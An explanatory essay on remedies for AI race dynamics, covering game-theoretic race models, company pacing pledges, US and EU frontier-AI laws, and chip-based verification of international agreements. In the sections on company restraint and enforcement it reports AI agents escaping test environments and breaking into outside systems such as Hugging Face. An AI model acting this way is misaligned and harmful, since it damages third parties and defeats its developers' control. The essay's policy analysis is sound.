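# Remedies for AI Race Dynamics: Regulation, Verification and International Coordination

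## What did the 2023 paper propose, and why would a race need outside remedies?

In an AI race, companies or states build and deploy artificial intelligence faster than they otherwise would because they fear being overtaken. The companies are the few that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and most are American. The states are mainly the United States and China. Critics fear that the race leads developers to skimp on testing and safeguards, and the remedies they propose range from ordinary safety regulation to treaties with inspections and publicly controlled AI projects.

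*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) collects many of these remedies. All three authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and wrote for a general audience. They posted the paper in June 2023 and last revised it that October.

The 2023 paper sorts the sources of catastrophe into four classes. Malicious use covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance by designing a pathogen. The AI race covers competitive pressure that pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them. Organisational risks are accidents, such as a laboratory leak. Rogue AIs are systems that escape human control through their own behaviour.

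The 2023 paper argues that failing to coordinate and stop AI races "would be the most likely cause ...", meaning one from which humanity could not recover. This is a judgement, since the paper gives no estimates for ranking its four classes of risk. The support for it is mostly industrial history. Ford, under pressure from imports, planned the Pinto in only 25 months and put the fuel tank where a rear collision could make it explode. Boeing rushed out an updated airliner to match Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. But the paper also describes the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters as accidents that happened when competitive pressure was low, so ending a race would remove only one cause of carelessness.

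The chapter on races closes with six suggestions, each a paragraph long:

- Safety regulation that holds all developers to a common standard, written before a catastrophe and not after it.
- Data documentation, under which companies report and justify the sources of their training data.
- Human oversight of key decisions, above all the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.
- AI for cyberdefence, so that AI-assisted attacks succeed less often.
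- International coordination, from informal agreements to treaties, preferably with verification (a means for each party to check that the others comply) and enforcement.
- Public control of general-purpose AI, which may "eventually be necessary", perhaps through a joint project of several nations.

Of the six measures on the list, regulation, international coordination and public control address the competition itself. Data documentation might slow developers a little. Human oversight and cyberdefence mostly limit the damage a race can do. The list does not include tracking AI chips. Hendrycks and colleagues bring up hardware and export controls under malicious use, as ways to limit who can obtain computing power, and return to chips in their suggestions on rogue AIs and in an appendix.

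### Why each side speeds up

The argument for outside remedies starts from the collective action problem, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off. Hendrycks and colleagues give a military example in which commanders estimate that more autonomous weapons carry a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, which could end in extinction, while holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. Commanders who see defeat as the end of everything they defend may rationally accept the 10% risk, and their opponents can reason the same way. If the two gambles are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 19%, and neither side has gained an advantage.

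A small game with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. Each can be careful or fast, and a catastrophe leaves everyone with 0. If both are careful, each has an even chance of the prize and the risk of catastrophe is 1%, so each expects 0.5 × 0.99 × 100 = 49.5. If only one is fast, it has a 90% chance of the prize, but the risk of catastrophe rises to 10%. The fast developer then expects 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81, and the careful one expects 9. If both are fast, the odds are even but the risk is 20%, so each expects 40.

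| A developer's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 49.5 | 9 |
| Fast | 81 | 40 |

A developer that chooses speed gets a payoff of 81 instead of 49.5 against a careful rival, and 40 instead of 9 against a fast one. Each developer therefore chooses speed whatever it expects of the other, and both end up with 40 when they could have had 49.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It arises even when both developers understand the danger, because the payoffs already include it. The danger can also be large, since speed keeps its advantage against a careful rival until the risk from one fast developer reaches 45%. A mutual promise to be careful would not hold, because each side gains by breaking it. Something outside the game, such as a penalty for speed, has to change the payoffs.

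The result depends on the numbers, especially on valuing a rival's safe success at zero, the same as a catastrophe. If each developer valued the other's success at 80, being careful would have a slightly higher expected value than being fast, whether the rival is careful (89.1 against 88.2) or fast (73.8 against 72).

The size of the risk can also change developers' incentives. Suppose the prize is again 100, with nothing for the loser, but one fast developer creates a 50% risk and two create a 60% risk. Against a careful rival, a developer can now expect 45 from being fast and 49.5 from being careful. Against a fast rival, it can expect 20 from being fast and 5 from being careful. Each side therefore prefers to be careful only if the other is, which makes this a trust dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a contest between states for superintelligence, AI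 far more capable than people, has this form. They reason that if superintelligence would confer a decisive military advantage, a race for it raises the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the system, so states that put survival first should prefer to cooperate.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have modelled the race as both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, uses the first, bleaker model, while Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) finds that adding existential risks to the payoffs could create conditions for cooperation. The choice of remedy depends on which model fits. Reliable reassurance may be enough in a trust dilemma, but it is useless without penalties in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because a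 party that knows its rival is being careful still gains by speeding up.

### Rivals, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already modelled a version of the race with any number of competitors. In the model, *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

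A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, and cutting corners mostly decides it when μ is small. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team gains by changing only its own choice.

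In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. It also adds a disaster risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The expected gain and the added risk balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero once μ reaches *en*. That probability rises with the number of teams, *n*, and the enmity between them, *e*.

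The other two cases give the teams more information. With μ set at 2, the formulas yield these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

In the model, less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. Having fewer teams usually does too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams then make it more likely that the winner is strong enough not to have cut its precautions. The race is safest when teams know nothing about capability, because a leader that can see a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Openness about capability may therefore fail to calm a race. The model doesn't test openness about precautions, since its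 teams cannot inspect one another's precautions and make their own conditional on what they find. A verified agreement would let them do so.

With full information, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, capped at total safety. This gives some support to people who would rather win the race than end it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead of China partly because it could use "a healthy lead" to improve safety. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that this assumes China would not start a preventive war as it fell behind and that the United States would use its lead for safety. Two rivals that both seek a long lead may also finish level, leaving neither with a lead to use for safety.

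In the model, a single winner takes the prize. Arbel and Tokson dispute this assumption in a May 2026 Lawfare article, arguing that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks quickly to rivals. If they are right, coming first is worth less than in the model, and developers have less reason to take risks to get there.

### Do companies hold back on their own?

Developers in a prisoner's dilemma should want an outside party to bind them all. On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked for something close to this in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Pacing means deliberately limiting how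 fast frontier capabilities advance without stopping development.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, listed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the letter's signatories. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduced a count in which signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

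Signing required little of the companies, and the leading ones may have their own reasons to welcome rules that preserve the current ranking. Anthropic's conduct earlier in the year is stronger evidence. According to Frontier Voices' *Competition*, a web page about rivalry among the laboratories, the company dropped the core pledge of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. It had pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever its rivals did. Hendrycks and colleagues had already used Anthropic as an example in 2023. They wrote that former OpenAI employees founded it to put more weight on safety, and then became convinced that they had to compete commercially.

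Other events of 2026 fit the two-player game less well, because a developer in that game would never pause. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). According to Nolan, OpenAI also deactivated one of the models involved and cut off its researchers' access to it, though it described that model as a prototype never intended for release.

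Part of the explanation is that the game crudely treats all harm as one catastrophe that everybody shares, whereas a model that deceives customers or hacks outsiders also brings lawsuits and lost business to the firm responsible. Companies therefore have selfish reasons to stop and repair a model they know to be faulty. The restraint was also partial. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated such incidents, but that both were said to be working on more powerful models at the same time. Some of the year's other delays were involuntary. Nolan recounts that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI stagger the launch of GPT-5.6.

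A brief pause is a much smaller sacrifice than letting a rival stay ahead for a year, and none of these episodes shows a company making the larger sacrifice. They are some evidence that a developer will pause after its own model has done harm, but very little evidence that it will slow down while competitors do not, which is the restraint the letter's signatories had in mind.

### Is there a race between states?

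Some scholars think the AI race between the United States and China is largely rhetoric. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge concluded that the narrative that China is racing to build superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this passage with approval.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* sets out much of the evidence. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring paths towards it. Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would require. American companies, meanwhile, have found the race useful. OpenAI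 mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the US government's AI Action Plan, including to argue for looser copyright rules. Opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

These sources overlap because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper that the Transformer article draws on. Rendall and colleagues add that they do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also note that the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd for a government determined to win a race.

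However, a story can still be true when a company has a motive for telling it. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they are pursuing AGI. Published plans are also a poor guide to what a government might do in secret, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China is not obviously racing "in public".

The sceptics still accept that companies are racing. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke write that the race to AGI continues, but "is being run between U.S. companies". If so, the US government could regulate most of the competitors through its own laws, and the treaties that the 2023 paper proposes are less urgent than the regulation it proposes. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative takes hold. In a trust dilemma,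 belief alone can start a race, because a party that would rather be careful speeds up once it expects the other to.

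## Can regulation stop developers from gaining by cutting corners?

If most of the companies in the race are American, one government can regulate most of them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a common safety standard removes the advantage of skipping safety work. A company that cannot legally sell a product without certain safeguards has a reason to develop them, and it loses less by doing so when its rivals must meet the same standard.

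The 2023 paper calls for rules to be in place before a catastrophe. It argues that these rules should favour safer companies over those with more money or better lawyers, and that regulators need independent staff so that they do not depend on the large developers for expertise.

### How large does a penalty have to be?

In the two-developer game, being fast gains a developer 31.5 against a careful rival and 31 against a fast one. Suppose a regulator catches a fast developer with probability *p* and fines it *F*. The developer no longer gains from being fast once *p* × *F* exceeds 31.5. If the regulator catches 90% of offenders, the fine must exceed 35. If it catches 30%, the fine must exceed 105, which is more than the prize of 100. A developer that had staked everything on winning might be unable to pay, so better detection would deter it more than raising the fine further.

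The calculation assumes that the regulator acts before any catastrophe. A fine imposed afterwards deters nobody in this game, because a catastrophe already leaves every player with a payoff of 0.

Legal liability has the same weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues propose it for developers of general-purpose AI, and suggest that strict liability, under which a company pays for harm without anyone having to prove fault, would push companies to reduce risks and buy insurance. That should work for harms that a company can afford to pay for. But a company cannot lose more than it owns, so a disaster that would cost the world trillions deters it little more than one that would only bankrupt it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), wants liability to depend on fault instead. He would not let a company escape liability by showing that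 it had complied with AI regulation, and he thinks that neither regulation nor liability is enough alone.

A rule can also reduce the advantage of speed directly, by letting a regulator hold back a model until its developer has done the safety work. If this cuts a fast developer's chance of beating a careful one from 90% to below 55%, the fast developer expects less than the 49.5 it would get by being careful too. A careful developer facing a fast rival expects at least 40.5, slightly more than the 40 it would get by also speeding up. Each developer therefore does better by being careful whatever its rival does, even without a fine.

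### When would regulation do harm?

Slowing developers down is a mistake if the benefits of speed outweigh its risks. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers copy whoever is doing better. The race takes *W* rounds of work and ends in a prize *B*. An unsafe developer works *s* times as fast as a safe one and saves the cost of precautions, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses its gains.

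When the prize is close, it outweighs everything else. Two safe developers share it and earn *B*/2*W* each per round, while two unsafe ones finish sooner and earn (1 − *p*)*sB*/2*W* each, so safety is better for the group when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. However, an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so others copy it. Safe conduct spreads only if it earns more on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents, which requires *p* to be above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

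If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the developers are collectively better off taking the risk, so regulation would leave them worse off. Above 78%, they choose safety without regulation. Regulation helps only between the two thresholds, where they would all prefer to be safe but end up unsafe. As the number of teams grows beyond two, the upper threshold rises until developers no longer choose safety on their own at any level of risk, because a larger field is more likely to include a team that cuts corners. When the prize is far off, the model also has a range in which developers are too cautious and would be better off with lighter monitoring.

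The model's threshold for regulation, a 33% risk of losing everything, is very high partly because speed in this model brings the prize sooner, whereas in the two-developer game it only changes who wins and how dangerous the race is. Han and colleagues also measure welfare by the developers' own payoffs. In a version where the developers share the setback, the thresholds for a short race stay the same, but neither version counts harm to people outside the race. Counting it would justify regulation at lower levels of risk. The model supports the claim that regulators need to know how dangerous a race is more strongly than it supports any particular threshold.

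In the model, a developer caught being unsafe is fined its income for that round. In a short race, this fine makes almost no difference, even if the developer also loses its income in every later round, because the final prize is so much larger.

### What do the laws in force require?

The European Union's AI Act (2024) applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, which comes close to the data documentation that the 2023 paper proposed. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

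American law requires less. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law reproduced in AGORA's public database of AI rules, puts the heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Compute, however, is an imperfect guide to capability. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers.

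The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has much the same core requirements as California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days. It also creates an oversight office that can write further rules. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 provides only for voluntary review.

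| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Power to hold back a model | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August | Commission can restrict access to the EU market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | In force | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | None on safety grounds, but large developers must register | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
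| US executive order | In force | None | None |

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, 2026). California's maximum fine equals eight minutes of this revenue, and New York's higher maximum equals 23 minutes. Both states had considered higher maximums. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 records a cut from $10 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes cuts from $10 million and $30 million. Even $30 million would be less than four hours of Anthropic's revenue.

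The European maximum fine, 3% of a year's turnover, is more serious. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, that is about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. Even if the company were certain to be caught, such a fine would deter only shortcuts worth less than $2 billion to it. The Commission's power to restrict market access is probably the bigger threat, since it can take away the sales that made the shortcut worthwhile.

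The American state laws also don't set a common standard. Each company writes its own framework, and the state can fine it for breaking its own promises, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little. SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February, the law would not have prevented the change but would have required the company to disclose it.

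The state laws also miss some incidents that should worry a regulator, because both define a critical safety incident narrowly. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, its developer must report this only if someone is injured, the harm meets the law's definition of a catastrophe, or the model has deceived its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that New York dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections from the final text of its law.

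### Has anyone enforced the rules?

Enforcement had barely begun by early December 2026. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which the state calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems.

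The European cases could depend on whether the AI Act applies to these tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers them, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the strongest law in force would do little to regulate a model before its release, while developers train it, test it and use it to build the next one.

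### What would a stronger law look like?

American legislation has stalled in Congress, and AI companies have drafted several of the proposals for it, including a framework OpenAI published in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that most of what OpenAI's framework needed to work did not yet exist. Its provisions for overriding state law were far more complete than its methods of measurement, its thresholds or its plans for the institutions that would assess models.

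Anthropic followed eight days later. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order to go further and make testing mandatory. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises the company's framework, under which developers would publish regular risk reports and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator. Federal law would override state law only on the safety functions it covered.

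A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress leaked in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

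In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. They go further than the leaked draft:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a frontier model whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed outside organisations would test every frontier model. The government could block releases and internal training through a defined administrative process.
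- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- **A speed limit.** A waiting period would apply before a much stronger model could help to build the next one.
- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes thresholds that would block models without matching gains in safety and security.

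The powers to block and delay are the important change because they reduce what a developer gains by being fast, without relying on a fine to outweigh that gain. They also apply during development, a stage that the 2023 paper's argument about unsellable products does not cover.

### How much time would a waiting period buy?

The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the gap to competitive and investor pressure. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident forced it to, which is more restraint than the two-developer game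 predicts.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposed waiting period in a model of AI takeoff from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model already allowed, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In his first pacing essay, in September, Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two". Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

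These figures come from one model of a process that nobody has observed in full, so the exact number of days means little. The reason for the small effect is more convincing, and it suggests that a waiting period cannot provide most of the time Amodei wants. It could still weaken the race by making each round less valuable to win. Parekh reports Amodei as saying that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A wait of two or three months would therefore give a close rival time to catch up before the leader could use its new model to pull further ahead.

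### Who would write and police the rules?

Critics see the companies' proposals as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic. They would require competitors to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

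This is a good reason not to let Anthropic draft the law, but not much of a reason to reject mandatory testing, since a rule can benefit its author and still make everyone safer. Compliance costs small firms proportionately more. The 2023 paper's condition about richer firms guards against this, and the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws partly addresses it.

Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators is harder to answer. Bank supervisors have authority because the government places them in banks and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator invited in by an AI company has neither advantage. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator on ordinary pay will be tempted to apply for one, and one paid enough to match that will probably depend on the industry's money. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron.

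Amodei's November proposal would make evaluators compulsory, but it doesn't address who pays them. New York offers a partial model for funding. Its new office will charge large developers a proportionate share of its running costs, so they will fund their supervisor without choosing it. It is unclear whether the office can recruit people who understand frontier models.

Rules also go out of date quickly, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as slow to act. California reviews its law's definitions every year, but the reviewers can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's office can write rules itself, so it should be able to act faster.

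### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

A waiting period that bound only American companies would shorten their lead over China. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If Chinese developers kept their pace, the four-month delay in Gould and Bostock's result would erase a third of a twelve-month lead or two-thirds of a six-month one.

Amodei's answer, quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), is to slow China down as well. The United States would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access to data centres, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and crack down on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). These measures would preserve the American lead only if they worked, and they might convince Beijing that the race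 was real.

The objection is weaker against testing and incident reports, which take far less time than a moratorium. It is also weaker in markets where foreign developers must follow the same rules, such as the EU. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says it may be good to start with domestic regulation, although the group's own plan puts international coordination first.

### Could the companies simply agree among themselves?

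An agreement between companies would be quicker than a law, but competition law is an obstacle. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

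Public statements in favour of slowing down are very different from a secret deal to restrict output, and the suit may fail. But companies that fear such suits will hesitate to discuss the dates and limits that any real agreement would need. A statute avoids most of this problem because companies can obey the same law without agreeing on anything with one another. It also binds a company that would have stayed out of a voluntary agreement. In Stanton's account, Amodei makes this point against self-regulation, arguing that one defector is enough to endanger the public.

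Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate. How any compromise treats state law will matter. Amodei now says a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further in most areas. A weak federal law that overrode California's and New York's laws could leave American developers with fewer duties than they have today.

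## Can computing power be monitored well enough to verify an agreement?

A government can search a company's offices but not a rival state's, so an agreement between states to limit AI needs another way to show that nobody is secretly training a forbidden model. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest tracking the hardware. They write that high-end AI chips can be "monitored and tracked, much like uranium", and that slowing AI would therefore not require invasive global surveillance. This is a form of compute governance, which means steering AI development by tracking or restricting the chips and data centres that provide compute, the computing power used to train or run AI.

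Two other proposals in the 2023 paper depend on such tracking, because neither works on chips that nobody has located. A "symmetric international off-switch" would let countries including the United States, Britain and China rapidly shut down AI systems worldwide if some went rogue. Legal liability for cloud providers, which rent out computing power, would give them a reason to check that AI agents on their machines are safe and to stop unsafe ones.

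### Why watch chips?

Computing power is easier to monitor than the algorithms, data and electricity that AI development also needs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that algorithms and data take up very little space and that electricity has many other uses. Chips are physical objects, and few companies make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reports that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, using specialised machines that governments can also track.

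The largest data centres are easy to spot because of their size and power use. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But Scher and Thiergart think searching for secret sites may only work for those with more than roughly 50,000 chips, since smaller AI sites look much like other data centres. They would rather track chips from the factory onwards.

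The comparison with uranium is reasonable for new chips but weaker for the millions already in use, which Scher and Thiergart believed nobody was tracking centrally when they wrote. A lost chip is also hard to find, because from a distance it looks like any other computer part. Knowing where a chip is does not show how it is being used, since the same chip can be used to answer customers' questions one day and to help train a forbidden model the next, without being moved.

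### How would verification work?

Baker and colleagues concentrate on large-scale activity, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Verification would have four steps:

1. Owners of large groups of chips declare what they have and where it is. Users declare what they ran on the chips, including the model, code and data, preferably through technology that keeps the details secret.
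2. Inspectors confirm the inventory. They visit the sites, check a random sample of chips against a registry and install cameras to make sure that chips do not leave.
3. Inspectors check the work. They can repeat part of a training run in a data centre that both sides trust, test the resulting model, and add up the chips' working hours to see how many remain unexplained.
4. Governments look for undeclared chips and sites, using factory records, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

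Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a run of that size would take about 69 million chip-hours, or about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. A site with 50,000 chips has 120 million chip-hours available in that time. If inspectors can confirm that 90 million of them went to permitted work, the remaining 30 million are too few for a forbidden run at that site.

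A state that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be caught. If inspectors would detect 90% of false declarations but only 30% of secret sites, the chance of catching a careful cheat is about 30%, and only a very heavy penalty would deter such a state.

### Which methods are ready?

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, and each could in principle cover all the steps on its own. The development times below are Scher and Thiergart's estimates for these or closely related devices.

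| Layer | How it works | Readiness | What the developer exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a record of its own work | Early versions exist; secure ones need at least two years | Possibly only a pass or fail result |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | One to two years to develop, about a year to install | Traffic between chips, analysed confidentially |
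| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers repeat part of the work | Technical problems unsolved; trusted data centres needed | Power readings, plus code and data for the repeated part |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Available now | Whatever employees report |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Available now | Whatever staff say |
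| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Available now | Whatever the agencies find |

The most discreet method needs new chips, which would take more than a year after development to replace a large share of those in use, so it would be among the slowest to arrive. It relies partly on Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties feed secret data into a program they have both approved and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions, which matters a great deal when the attacker may be the state that owns the chips.

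Using several layers helps if they fail independently. If each of the six layers had a 30% chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 88% chance, and the three that exist now would have a 66% chance. These estimates are probably too optimistic, because whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence all work less well against a small and loyal team.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a simpler method that needs no access to code. Chips training a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips answering questions in text exchange much less. Inspectors could therefore make sure that chips are in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Existing technology would need only minor changes. However, the limits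 might also block legitimate work with images or video.

Overall, they think physical access can often make up for missing technology. Verification would probably be feasible even if states needed it very soon, but it would take a lot of political will, and most of the methods they review still need years of research.

Giving inspectors access also exposes valuable secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a recent example from a company that had agreed to the inspection. METR, an independent evaluator, could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. Outsiders still had to trust METR for much of the assessment, and a rival government would find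 that harder to accept.

### How fast does a compute threshold go out of date?

The number of chips needed for a given AI capability falls quickly as developers find more efficient ways to train models, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match the result of the 29,000-chip run with about 4,800 chips after one year and 800 after two. After one year, the equivalent run would need fewer than 12 million chip-hours, so the 30 million unexplained chip-hours in the earlier example would be more than enough.

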